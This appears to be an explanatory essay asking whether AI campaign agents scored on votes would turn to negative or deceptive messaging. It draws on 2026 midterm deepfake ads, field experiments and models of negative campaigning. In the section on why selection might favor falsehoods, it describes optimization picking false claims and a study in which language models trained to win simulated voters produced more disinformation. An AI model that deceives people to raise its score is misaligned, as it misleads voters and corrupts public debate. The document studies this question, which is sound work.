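# Will AI campaign agents that maximize votes turn to negative and misleading campaigning?

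## What a vote-maximizing campaign agent does, and what counts as negative or misleading

Political campaigns have long written several versions of an advertisement and tried to find out which one works. A campaign agent is an AI system that takes over much of this job, writing, testing, selecting or placing messages with little human choice at each step. It is vote-maximizing if its operators score and adjust it by how much its messages raise a candidate's share of the vote, or by an estimate of that. Unless someone adds a further rule, the score does not measure whether the messages are fair or true.

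This raises three questions: whether selection for votes would favor attacks on opponents, whether it would favor demobilization (here meaning efforts to keep an opponent's supporters from voting), and whether it would favor deception. The answers may differ, since a candidate could gain votes from attacks that are all true, or lose votes by lying.

### The loop

Suppose a candidate for mayor has an agent handle the campaign's messaging. The agent writes 200 short messages on bus fares, crime and the candidate's record, and then tests them. The most direct test shows each message to randomly chosen voters and asks how they will vote. Cheaper tests use a proxy for real votes, such as clicks, donations, or the reactions of a simulated audience (language models that play voters with given ages, jobs and opinions). The agent keeps the ten messages that score best, sends them out as ads or texts,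 measures the response, and writes the next 200 as variations on the winners. Its builders may add a reward model, a second model trained on past results to predict scores, so that the agent can screen thousands of drafts without surveying anyone.

This loop can make a campaign more negative without anyone deciding that it should be. If critical messages score slightly better in the first round, more of the second round's drafts will be critical, and their share can keep growing in later rounds. The same is true of any trait that scores well, including harmless ones such as a mention of the candidate's hometown.

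Campaigns already run single rounds of the loop by hand. Blue Rose Research's *New Research on Gas Prices* (2026) tested 21 messages on 5,474 people over four days in May and ranked them by how much they moved vote choice, compared with messages the polling firm had tested on other subjects. It advised Democrats to use those above the 50th percentile. The best one, which blamed President Trump's war with Iran for gas and grocery prices, reached the 91st percentile; the weakest Democratic message reached the 41st. Testing can only select from the messages somebody wrote, and 18 of the 19 Democratic ones criticized Trump or his party. The ranking therefore shows which attacks did well but gives little evidence on whether attacks work better than promoting Democrats. The memo doesn't mention AI. An agent would add more drafts and more rounds. Swayable's *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns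 in 2026*, from a company that sells ad tests to campaigns, recommends several rounds, testing concepts first, then messages, then finished ads.

### What AI did in 2026, and what people still decided

In the 2026 US midterm congressional elections, AI tools helped with every step of the loop, but it was mostly people who connected the steps.

Writing was the most common public-facing use of AI. In Campaigns & Elections' *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI*, 59% of the 68 professionals surveyed drafted copy with AI and 53% generated images, video or other ad material, while only 23% used it to choose which voters to target. Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political ads, had counted 220 made at least partly with AI by mid-October.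 The Democratic research group American Bridge also used AI to find material for attacks, vetting about 250 Republican candidates, according to The Decoder's *US campaigns now run on AI at nearly every step*, which cites a New York Times report.

Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that Republican campaigns tested ads with Aaru, a platform that builds pools of simulated voters and predicts how they will respond. Trent Wisecup, a Republican ad maker, describes his own method in *AI Didn't Make Me Faster. It Made Me Better* (2026). He gave Google's Gemini 125 of his award-winning ads and now revises each important script until Gemini grades it an A. He then asks Anthropic's Claude for a second grade, because he knows that models flatter their users. For the biggest projects, he also tries the script on two AI personas, a man and a woman of the kind his candidate needs to win.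 Wisecup still leads the writing and makes the revisions, but his scores come from models and are only an indirect measure of the votes an ad would win.

That distance can be large. A synthetic respondent is a prediction of what a person might answer, as Allen Porter stresses in *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), and errors are harder to notice when the prediction is plausible. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that simulated polls in 14 races missed the final margin by 8.3 points on a standard measure of error, compared with 6.4 for averages of ordinary polls. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the result. Forecasting a race is also a different task from ranking two ads. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) covers a commercial campaign in which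 AI-made visuals drew more clicks than human designers' work, but clicks don't necessarily indicate support, since a voter may click on an ad out of disgust.

Text-messaging systems came closest to a working agent. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that AI systems using campaign-approved material could hold thousands of text conversations a day and in some cases tried to change voters' minds. They also recorded what voters cared about, and campaigns used this information to shape later messages. Here too, a human almost always wrote and sent the first text, and the AI took over when the voter replied, according to a Republican strategist in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). One vendor told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations by July.

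In the spring, few campaigns let AI carry out several steps unaided. AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026), a March survey of 213 members of the American Association of Political Consultants, found that 57% used AI daily but only 13% actively used agents that perform multi-step tasks with minimal human direction. Another 26% had experimented with such agents. Agent use may have risen by November, since daily AI use had climbed from 34% a year earlier and investors were promoting agents. *A debrief from Higher Ground's California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026), from Higher Ground Labs, a fund that backs Democratic campaign technology, describes a plan to get agent tools into real races before the end of the year. Consultants had few objections in principle, and 80% of those in the AAPC survey called it ethical to have machine learning test and optimize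 digital ads for persuasion or fundraising.

### Negative, uncivil and misleading

An ad can be negative, uncivil or misleading without being either of the other two, though people often use the three words interchangeably. Negative campaigning is criticism of an opponent, whether true or false, fair or unfair. A contrast ad criticizes the opponent and also promotes its own candidate. Incivility concerns manner and includes insults, slurs and mockery. A misleading claim is a false statement, or a true one presented in a way that leaves a false belief.

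The lines below come from an invented race between Hale and Marsh, two members of a city council.

| Ad line | The facts | Negative? | Uncivil? | Misleading? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hale voted to raise bus fares. Twice." | She did, and fares rose both times | Yes | No | No |
| "Hale raised your bus fare. Marsh will fight to freeze it." | The same votes; Marsh has proposed a freeze | Yes (contrast) | No | No |
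| "Hale is a leech and a clown." | An insult, with nothing to check | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Hale voted against school lunches." | She opposed a whole budget, then backed a separate bill that paid for the lunches | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Since Marsh took office: 4,000 new jobs." | A factory approved before his election brought nearly all of them | No | No | Yes |

The first line is a fair attack, and voters who ride the bus may be glad to know about it. The last line is misleading, even though it is praise. A study that sorts ads only by tone counts both the true bus-fare attack and the school-lunch distortion as negative, but not the jobs claim, so evidence that negative ads win or lose votes doesn't show whether misleading ads do.

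Real ads can be harder to classify. In November 2025 Mike Collins, a Republican running for the Senate in Georgia, released a deepfake (synthetic video or audio of a person saying or doing what they did not) of the Democratic senator Jon Ossoff. Axios reports that Ossoff appears to say in it that he has only ever seen a farm on Instagram. He never said this, so the ad misleads any viewer who thinks the clip is real. A Texas ad from Ken Paxton's Senate campaign is less clear. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, reports that it put real past remarks by Paxton's opponent, James Talarico, into an invented scene in which Talarico rewrites the Book of Genesis. A notice about AI appears after 20 seconds. Viewers who learn from the ad what Talarico once said come away with a true belief, but any who think he said it all at once, at a desk with a Bible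 and crayons, have been misled. A researcher would have to ask viewers what they now believe to find out how many are in each group, and a test that records only vote choice doesn't do this.

### What one voter is worth

Take 1,000 voters, split 500 to 500. A campaign can gain from a message in several ways, and they do not pay equally.

| What the message does | Votes | Vote share | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
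| Nothing | 500–500 | 50.0% | 0 |
| Wins over 10 of the opponent's voters | 510–490 | 51.0% | 20 |
| Keeps 10 of the opponent's voters at home | 500–490 | about 50.5% | 10 |
| Brings out 10 new supporters | 510–500 | about 50.5% | 10 |

Winning over an opponent's voter changes the margin by two votes, because one side loses a vote and the other gains it. Keeping that voter at home changes it by only one, so a campaign must keep two opposing voters at home to match one convert. It must also keep more of the opponent's voters at home than its own. A message that keeps 10 voters at home on each side of a 500 to 500 race leaves it tied at 490 to 490.

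"Maximize votes" can mean several things, which can favor different messages. Suppose a candidate leads by 600 to 400. One message would bring out 20 new supporters, for a margin of 220 and a share of 60.8%. Another would keep 15 opponents from voting, for a margin of 215 and a share of 60.9%. An agent scored on margin would pick the first message, and an agent scored on vote share would pick the second.

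The choice changes again if the agent is scored by its chance of winning. Suppose its candidate trails by 30 votes. A safe message would certainly cut the gap by 10. A harsh attack has a 30% chance of improving the margin by 40 votes and a 70% chance of worsening it by 30 through backlash, the support an attacker loses for attacking. On average the attack worsens the margin by 9 votes, so an agent that maximizes expected votes rejects it. But an agent that maximizes its chance of winning chooses the attack, because it wins 30% of the time and the safe message always loses. If the candidate were 30 votes ahead, that agent would choose the safe message, since the attack could only put a sure win at risk.

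### How researchers measure an effect

In a randomized test, researchers use chance to decide who sees the message and who sees something unrelated or nothing. This makes the two groups alike on average in age, party and everything else, so a later difference in how they plan to vote comes from the message or from luck.

Small effects are hard to tell from luck. Suppose 52% of 1,000 people who saw an ad back the candidate, compared with 50% of 1,000 people who did not see it. With groups of this size, chance typically shifts the gap by about 2.2 percentage points even if the ad does nothing, so a two-point gap is weak evidence that the ad worked. Reducing that error to half a point requires about 20,000 people in each group. Picking the top scorer from many messages makes the problem worse. If an agent tests 100 equally good messages on 1,000 people each, the top scorer will on average look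 about four points better than the rest, purely by luck. A careful campaign therefore retests its winners on new people before trusting their scores.

Researchers often restate results as an effect size, the difference between two groups measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely answers spread. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p*, the standard deviation is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.5, or 50 percentage points, in an even race. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) use this conversion in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, an analysis of campaigns' own ad tests, to show that 1.5 percentage points equals 0.03 standard deviations. That is tiny by the usual standards of psychology, but it could decide a close election. An ad's effect outside a survey is probably even smaller, because surveys question people right after they see the ad.

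A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. Suppose one study finds a gain of 3 points with a typical error of 2, and a larger one finds no gain with a typical error of 1. The usual weight is one divided by the square of the error, so the studies get weights of 0.25 and 1, and the combined estimate is 0.6 points. Many meta-analyses also estimate how much the true effect varies from study to study. This variation can matter more than the average for a campaign agent, because if attacks do nothing on average but some work well, an agent that tests enough of them may find the ones that work. The usual weakness of a meta-analysis is missing studies, because researchers publish striking results more readily than dull ones.

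### Three answers

Evidence of this kind bears on three rival predictions. The first is that vote-seeking systems will attack and deceive, because they can test enough messages to find whichever attacks and falsehoods win votes. The second is that attacks and deception will rarely be worth selecting, because they win few votes and have drawbacks of their own. The third is that the outcome depends mainly on how people score the system: which voters or stand-ins for voters it learns from, over what period, and whether a false claim counts against it.

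## The case that vote-seeking systems will attack and deceive

The argument for this prediction starts with how human campaign professionals behave. They are paid to win, and they attack opponents often. An AI agent with the same goal, thousands more drafts to choose from, and no career at stake should behave the same way or worse.

### What professionals already do

*The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns* (Lau, Sigelman and Rovner, 2007) reports that in the 2006 House elections, 83% of the ads from the Democrats' national campaign committee and 89% of those from the Republicans' were negative, up from 1% and 46% two years earlier. The jump is less dramatic than it looks, because the records began only in 2004 and the three political scientists knew of no solid evidence that the 2006 campaign as a whole was more negative than earlier ones. A new law required candidates for federal office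 to appear in their own ads and say that they approved them, which may have shifted attacks from candidates to parties and other groups outside the candidates' own campaigns.

By 2024, the tone of campaign ads clearly differed by sponsor. The Wesleyan Media Project (2026) sorted 2.6 million television ad airings in that year's House, Senate and presidential races, from September 1 to Election Day, by sponsor and tone. Its counts give the following breakdown.

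| Who paid | Airings | Negative | Contrast | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates alone | 1,304,000 | 29% | 37% | 34% |
| Candidates with parties | 307,000 | 48% | 32% | 20% |
| Outside groups alone | 867,000 | 71% | 21% | 8% |
| Parties alone | 92,000 | 97% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| All sponsors | 2,607,000 | 48% | 30% | 22% |

"Negative" in this table means ads that only attack. If contrast ads are included, 78% of airings criticized an opponent. Of the about 92,000 spots that parties paid for alone, 55 were positive.

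Since all of these sponsors presumably wanted their side to win, the most likely explanation for the gap between them is backlash. Voters who find a candidate's ad nasty can vote against the candidate, but they can't vote against an outside group. If that is right, an agent working for an outside group would face a weaker penalty for attacking than one working for a candidate. This matters because outside groups pay for much of the advertising in big races. They accounted for 82.5% of ad spending in the Texas Senate race between September 8 and 27, 2026, according to an October release from the Wesleyan Media Project (2026).

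Pro-Trump advertising in the 2024 presidential race was even harsher. *Understanding the Message(s)* (Ridout, Fowler and Franz, 2025) found that less than 0.5% of pro-Trump airings in the general election were positive. Kamala Harris's side ran many positive ads in the summer, when it was introducing her, but very few in the final weeks. Yet over 90% of pro-Trump advertising and over 70% of pro-Harris advertising dealt mainly with policy, so most of these attacks concerned what the opponent had done or would do in office.

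The evidence on tone for 2026 is more impressionistic. In *Campaigns spend big to sway voters with increasingly personal attack ads*, Desjardins (2026) reported in late October that attacks were getting "more personal and more artificial", although much of the money was still spent on ads about voters' finances.

Practitioners and academics explain this by saying that attacks move voters. Thomas Reynolds, who chaired the Republicans' House committee in 2006, argued that if positive ads moved voters as much as negative ones did, campaigns would run more of them. Connecticut Public's *Connecticut gubernatorial race is most negative in nation study finds* (2014) covers a race in which nearly 80% of ads were negative. In it, Erika Franklin Fowler, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, says that polls do tend to move with negativity and that campaigns keep attacking because people seem to respond.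 David Schweidel, a marketing professor who tracked the 2026 Senate races, says in Goizueta Business School's *Why Negative Campaign Ads Work* (2026) that negative ads work because attacks are what voters remember.

### What campaigns did with AI in 2026

If the habits of campaign professionals are a guide, campaigns will probably use a cheap new tool to attack opponents. The 2026 midterms were the first chance to see this on a large scale.

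| Counted through | AI-made ads | Spending | From Republicans or their allies | No AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 52% |
| September 4 | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 69% |
| October 11 | 220 | $137 million | over 80% | over 70% |
| After the election | not given | $187 million | 90% | not given |

The May figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), and the September figures come from its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Political Wire's *The AI Attack-Ad Nightmare Is Coming True* (2026) relays the October totals. The share without a disclaimer comes from Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026), and the last row comes from Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*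 (2026). Deck credits the journalism institute Poynter and puts the total at more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. Democratic sponsors' share of the ads fell from 18% in May to 11% in September. Omitting a disclaimer was often legal, since no federal rule requires one and state laws vary.

Part of the growth reflects closer checking, since Wesleyan's coders had only just begun to check ads for AI in May. The project finds these ads through press reports, disclaimers and its staff's suspicions, and it warns that it misses many. These methods catch a fake video of a famous opponent more easily than an AI-made sunset behind a candidate's family, so the count probably overstates how much of campaigns' AI work went into attacks. Neither the May nor the September release sorts the ads by tone. Spending on the known AI ads was also modest compared with other ad spending. Senate races alone drew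 $463 million in ads between September 28 and October 11, more than three times what all the known AI ads had cost by then.

Still, many of the ads that came to light would have been hard to make before. Republican campaigns used AI to show their opponents beside figures such as Hillary Clinton and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). In Maine, an ad showed a Republican candidate for governor holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama patted him on the back.

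James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was probably the most frequent known target. In March the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's Senate campaign arm, released a video in which a synthetic Talarico reads out posts the real one wrote years earlier. The label "AI-generated" was in easy-to-miss type in the lower right-hand corner, according to the Express Tribune (2026). In June Citizens for Sanity, a conservative nonprofit, released six AI-made ads mocking him. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) compares those ads with what he had said.

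One of the six ads shows Talarico rolling out a mat that reads "Everybody is welcome" at the border, to cheers from armed and tattooed men. He had said that the border should have "a giant welcome mat out front, and a lock on the door", so the ad misleads by leaving out the lock. In another ad he sings, to a tune from *The Sound of Music*, about changing the gender of "all your offspring", though he had said in an interview that month that he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors. Few viewers can have thought the singing was real, but some may well have believed that the lyrics reflected his views. The ads had about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook by June 22.

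In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at UC Irvine, suggests that a fake can do damage even if it fools nobody, because viewers who see a politician do something bad may go on feeling worse about that politician while knowing the scene was synthetic. An agent scored on vote choice would pick up that effect and keep the ad. In the same article, the legal scholar Nathaniel Persily worries less about duped viewers than about politicians dismissing real footage as fake.

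### Did the AI ads win votes?

Their sponsors mostly lost. Democrats took both chambers of Congress, and Talarico beat Ken Paxton to become the first Democrat to win a Texas Senate seat since 1988, as McFall (2026) reports in *The 5 worst campaigns of the 2026 midterms*. In an earlier local race near Columbus, Ohio, three Republican-endorsed men ran AI-generated clips of their three female opponents saying outrageous things and also lost, according to The New York Times' *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us*.

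None of this shows that the ads backfired. The president's party usually loses seats in a midterm, and forecasters had expected a Democratic win, though a smaller one. The ads may have narrowed some defeats or widened them, and only a randomized test could show which.

Democrats expected a backlash. Shuham (2026), in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical*, describes an ad in which Talarico walks through a warehouse full of television sets playing the Republican attacks and denies them one by one. Democrats had some reason to expect a backlash, since 85% of Americans in a March poll cited in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) expected AI-made political content to spread misinformation about the midterms. But general distrust of AI does not measure how many votes such content loses.

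Both parties wanted to win, but only one made heavy use of AI, which counts against the view that wanting to win is enough to produce these ads. Democrats still ran attack ads. Another Talarico ad, labeled "Made by humans, not AI", accused Paxton of "selling off Texas" for data centers. The parties disagreed about how voters would react to synthetic video.

Republicans, like other campaigners, used to be less confident about using AI. Tuquero cites a November 2025 study by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, which found that campaigns were wary of generative AI because they feared how the press and the public would react. Isabel Linzer, an analyst at the center, thinks the Trump administration's regular use of AI images has since helped normalize them. If she is right, the backlash that campaigns feared can shrink within a year or two.

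### Who attacks whom

Stergios Skaperdas and Bernard Grofman's *Modeling Negative Campaigning* (1995) examines when attacking helps a candidate, treating a campaign as a choice about how to use limited resources. In the model, positive campaigning wins over undecided voters, while an attack drives away some of the opponent's supporters and, through backlash, a smaller share of the attacker's own.

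Suppose the leader has 500 supporters, the trailing candidate has 300, and 200 voters are undecided. A positive ad wins 5% of the undecided voters, or 10 votes. An attack drives off 4% of the target's supporters and 2% of the attacker's. If the trailing candidate attacks, the leader loses 20 votes and the trailing candidate loses 6, a net gain of 14, which is more than the positive ad's 10. If the leader attacks, the trailing candidate loses 12 and the leader loses 10, a net gain of only 2. The trailing candidate should therefore attack and the leader should stay positive, because an attack drives off a percentage of each side's supporters and the leader has more of them.

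With three candidates, the model predicts that nobody attacks the weaker of their two opponents. Attacks therefore either come from the front-runner or target the front-runner, and nobody attacks the candidate in last place.

Joseph Harrington and Gregory Hess propose a different cause of negative campaigning in *A Spatial Theory of Positive and Negative Campaigning* (1996). Their model places candidates and voters on a line from left to right. Voters prefer a candidate who seems close to them, and they also care about personal qualities such as honesty or competence. A candidate can campaign positively, by seeming to move toward the middle, or negatively, by making the opponent seem further from it. The model predicts that the candidate whom voters rate lower on personal qualities will run the more negative campaign.

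The reason is that the voter torn between the two candidates is closer to the one with less personal appeal. Suppose candidate A is at 3 on a ten-point line and candidate B is at 7, a voter's dislike of a candidate equals the square of the distance between them, and B's personal appeal reduces that dislike by 8. A voter at 4 is then exactly torn, because A is one step away, for a dislike of 1, and B is three steps away, for a dislike of 9 less 8. If A seems to move half a step closer, the voter's dislike of A falls from 1 to 0.25, a gain of 0.75 for A. If A instead makes B seem half a step more extreme, the squared distance to B rises from 9 to 12.25, a gain of 3.25. Attacking therefore gains A more than four times as much as moving closer. B does better by moving closer, which gains 2.75, than by making A seem more extreme, which gains 1.25.

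The Talarico ads closely resemble A's strategy. They said little about Paxton and tried to make Talarico seem far from an ordinary Texan. Cutting the mention of a lock from his remark about the border had the same effect. But one race that fits the strategy after the event is weak evidence for it, and the Republicans' heavy use of AI in a year when they expected to lose fits Skaperdas and Grofman's account just as well.

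Neither model predicts that everybody attacks. An agent whose candidate is popular and comfortably ahead might run a positive campaign, and the same software could turn harsh if the polls turned against the candidate. The models also don't distinguish true attacks from false ones, so A gains the same amount when B appears to move from 7 to 7.5, whether or not B really is that extreme.

### Why selection might favor falsehoods

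The argument that vote-seeking agents will deceive applies even if lies aren't especially persuasive. Hale, the invented council member, has cast a limited number of votes, but there is no limit to the things she never did. An agent free to use both true and false claims therefore has many more messages to choose from, and the best of them will score at least as high, by the agent's own measure, as the best true one.

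If the agent drafts 100 true messages and 900 false ones, and the two groups' scores have the same average and spread, the top scorer will be false nine times out of ten because there are more false messages. If false claims also tend to be more surprising or alarming than the truth, the top scorer is even more likely to be false.

AI makes the larger pool easier to draw on. Adrian Shelley, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, told Tuquero that fakes of this kind would once have taken a full movie studio, and few candidates would have gone to the trouble. In an early experiment, Batu El and James Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated voters, and the models produced more disinformation as their vote share rose.

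The nine-in-ten figure rests on two assumptions that may be wrong. The first is that the agent writes that many false drafts, which depends on how its developers trained it and what its operators allow. The second is that a message doesn't lose votes for being false. If journalists expose some lies and voters punish the candidate for them, false messages will win fewer votes on average, but an agent will learn to avoid them only if it measures results for long enough to detect the loss.

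### The race

Even a campaign that would rather not attack may feel it has to. Suppose Hale and Marsh start level, and an attack gains three points for whoever makes it. Each cell shows Hale's share first.

| | Marsh stays positive | Marsh attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Hale stays positive** | 50–50 | 47–53 |
| **Hale attacks** | 53–47 | 50–50 |

Whatever Marsh does, Hale gains three points by attacking, and the same holds for Marsh. Both attack, and the race is level again.

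This resembles the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each act sensibly and both end up worse off. But the candidates' vote shares always add up to 100 percent, so when both sides attack, neither loses votes compared with a clean race. The loss falls on the public. Lau and colleagues reviewed the research and found that negative campaigning slightly lowers trust in government and people's sense that they can influence politics. Neither candidate's score includes that harm, so two vote-maximizing agents would have no reason to agree on a truce, even if they could be sure that both would keep it.

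The race argument depends on the three-point gain from attacking. If attacks gain nothing, all four cells are 50–50 and neither side is under pressure to attack. The argument can explain why attacks would spread once they win votes, but it can't show that attacks win votes.

### Does practice show what works?

Most of the case so far relies on Reynolds's inference that campaigns attack because attacking works. Lau and colleagues' own statistical review weakens that inference, because it found no reliable gain in votes. They were puzzled that the research didn't match what well-paid professionals believed, and they seriously considered whether their earlier review, which had reached the same result, was wrong.

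Professionals could be wrong about attacks for years without finding out, because it is hard to tell from election results whether attacks work. Suppose that attacking is worth one point, and that everything else in a race, from the economy to the candidates' looks, typically shifts the result by five. To measure the value of attacking to within half a point, a consultant would have to compare about 200 races with attacks and 200 without. Nobody runs that many, and races without attacks are scarce. In 2006 both House campaign committees attacked in more than four-fifths of their ads, and Reynolds's committee lost the House.

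Practitioners offer other evidence that is just as hard to interpret. Lau and colleagues quote a former leader of New Mexico's state senate who says you can watch an opponent's ratings fall while the negative ad runs. That may be true, but the attacker's own ratings may be falling too, and other events in the same weeks could explain the opponent's drop.

People remember negative campaigns more readily when they succeed. The standard example is the 1988 presidential race, in which George H. W. Bush came from ten points behind to beat Michael Dukakis after harsh ads. One of them was about Willie Horton, a murderer who committed further violent crimes while on leave from a Massachusetts prison. The political scientist John Geer has since shown that Dukakis attacked as early and as often as Bush did, and that Bush had closed the gap before any of the negative campaigning began.

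Fewer people remember the ad that Doug Forrester, the Republican, ran late in the 2005 race for governor of New Jersey. It quoted the former wife of his opponent, Jon Corzine, who had said that Corzine let his family down and would probably let New Jersey down too. Corzine won by about ten points. Forrester was already behind, so his defeat doesn't prove that the ad hurt him, but Bush's victory doesn't prove that the Horton ad helped either.

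Consultants also have their own reasons to like attacks. Many earn a percentage of what the campaign spends on advertising, and an attack that provokes a reply can mean more ads on both sides. A consultant who loses after holding back will face harder questions from clients than one who loses fighting. Attacks also draw free press coverage, which feels like success even when some of it is fact-checking, as with the Talarico ads. People in the trade admire attacks too. Kight (2026), in *The brutal 2026 attack ads even rivals had to respect*, reported that strategists had singled out for praise a series of ads against Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas. The article appeared at about 7 p.m. Eastern on election day, before the polls in Kansas had closed, so their praise can't have rested on the result.

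Even if the professionals are wrong and attacks don't win votes, AI campaign agents could still use them. Language models learn to write ads from the ads people have written, most of which criticize somebody. An agent could keep attacking because it drafts from those examples, or because it scores its drafts with a model trained on the ads consultants prefer.

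## The case that attack and deception will not be worth selecting

An agent scored on votes will favor attacks only if they win votes. Skeptics doubt that attacks win many, because most campaign messages seem to change few votes whatever their tone. They also argue that the agent would detect drawbacks to attacking that human strategists overlook, and that campaigns could become more critical without becoming more deceptive.

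### How few votes messages move

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, the political scientists Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and ads with nine of their own. These experiments test messages within real campaigns, usually by randomizing whom the campaign contacts. Their best estimate of the effect of such campaigning on candidate choice in a general election is zero. The table gives their averages for the earlier experiments, with the range of true effects reasonably consistent with the data.

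| Election and timing | Average effect (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

The first row means that a campaign wins over about one voter for every 800 it contacts in the last two months. On the most optimistic reading, it wins over one in 175.

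Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that by the fall most voters have heard all they care to know about the candidates and follow their party. Primaries and ballot measures give voters no party label to follow, so messages can persuade more of them. The nine new experiments, all on door-to-door canvassing by one labor-backed group, support this. Canvassers raised support for their candidate by about 11 points in a Philadelphia mayoral primary, but had no effect on average in the experiments that measured it in the last two months of the 2016 general election.

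Early contact with voters in a general election can look effective, but its effect can fade before they vote. Rick Perry's television ads in a race for governor of Texas raised his support by 5.4 points early on, but the gain disappeared within a week, and the same ads had no detectable effect closer to the election. An agent that tested its messages in June could therefore spend the summer refining attacks that would not win votes in November.

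These experiments mostly show whether contact works at all, not whether attacks work better than praise. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small*, compared the two directly. In 29 weeks between March and Election Day 2016, they randomly assigned a total of 34,000 Americans to watch either current presidential campaign ads or, for comparison, a car insurance ad. Everyone then rated the candidates and said how they would vote.

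Across 59 experiments on 49 ads, the average ad moved a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero even in a study this large. The researchers found no large differences in the ads' effects between Democrats, Republicans and independents, between battleground states and the rest, or between ads from candidates and ads from outside groups. They also concluded that attack ads worked about as well as promotional ones.

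That last result is less firm than the others. The statistical model estimated that attack ads moved vote choice 2.8 points more than promotional ads did, with a typical error of 1.6 points. Chance could explain the gap, but the data also fit a real advantage for attack ads, one large enough that any campaign would want it. The comparison is also lopsided, since only eight ads promoted Hillary Clinton and three promoted Donald Trump, while 41 attacked one or the other. The true effects of individual ads also seemed to vary, with a standard deviation of about 2 points, so an agent that could identify the best ads might gain well over the average ad's effect.

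Survey tests can overstate an ad's effect by questioning people right after they see it. Nickerson and Rogers (2020) describe another problem in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think*, arguing that experiments overstate a campaign's effect when they isolate one part of it from everything else voters hear.

The effect of a single contact may also understate the effect of a whole campaign, as Kalla and Broockman acknowledge, because many effects too small to detect could add up. Two large studies of longer exposure offer little support for this idea. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott and colleagues (2026) removed political ads from the feeds of random groups of users for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. They found no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarization, views of the candidates or turnout among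 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. However, this was a weak test of persuasion, because most of the presidential ads were aimed at a party's own supporters and fundraising ads were the most common kind.

*A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) studied an $8.9 million program that spent eight months trying to turn persuadable voters against Trump and toward Joe Biden. The program did not change turnout on average. That result doesn't show whether the ads changed anyone's choice of candidate.

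### What a score based on votes would include

The skeptics' second argument is that an agent would count losses that people in campaigns tend to ignore. If Hale attacks Marsh and each loses 12 votes, Hale's margin doesn't change, so an agent scored on that margin has no reason to repeat the attack. The agent would also drop a false claim that wins 30 votes but loses 40 after a newspaper exposes it days later, provided the agent is still measuring the claim's effect by then.

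The size of these losses is an empirical question, but some researchers think they are large enough that attacking is not worthwhile. The Polarization Research Lab, an academic group that studies partisan hostility, concludes in a research review that negative campaigning is "at best, a wash" for the attacker. The lab advises candidates to work on turnout and name recognition instead. An agent free to choose among these methods might reach the same conclusion.

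The agent would also have little reason to defer to campaign professionals. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) reports that professionals did no better than members of the public at predicting the effects of 172 messages on 21 political issues. If their belief that attacks work is no more reliable than their other predictions, an agent that learned from tests could correct it.

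Strategists also attack to get on the news. In *Fanning the Flames* (2010), John Geer put this idea to 19 people, including consultants and journalists, and 17 agreed that news coverage had given presidential campaigns more reason to run negative ads. In 2004 a group called Swift Boat Veterans for Truth ran ads attacking John Kerry. About a million people saw the ads on television, but by September 80% of Americans had heard something about them.

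An agent scored on votes would value news coverage only for the votes it brought. If coverage does move votes, the experiments behind the skeptics' case would not detect it, because they compare people who saw an ad with people who did not, and news about the ad reaches both groups. Kalla and Broockman say that their evidence doesn't cover what campaigns achieve through the media. An agent that ran the same kind of test would also miss this effect, and might undervalue an outrageous attack that reporters would repeat for a week.

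Scoring an agent on real votes is also difficult in practice, because ballots are secret and officials count them once, after the campaign is over. Researchers can still estimate a campaign's effect on votes by having it contact randomly chosen precincts and comparing the official counts there with those in the other precincts. Kalla and Broockman found an average effect of −0.02 points in experiments of this kind. But each experiment takes a whole election, so an agent that rewrites its messages every day has to rely on a faster measure.

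### Would more attacks mean more deception?

Even if agents did favor attacks, voters might end up better informed. John Geer's *In Defense of Negativity* (2006) makes this argument. Geer begins by pointing out that all ads exaggerate, including positive ones. Candidates won't advertise their own weaknesses, so voters will hear about them only if opponents bring them up.

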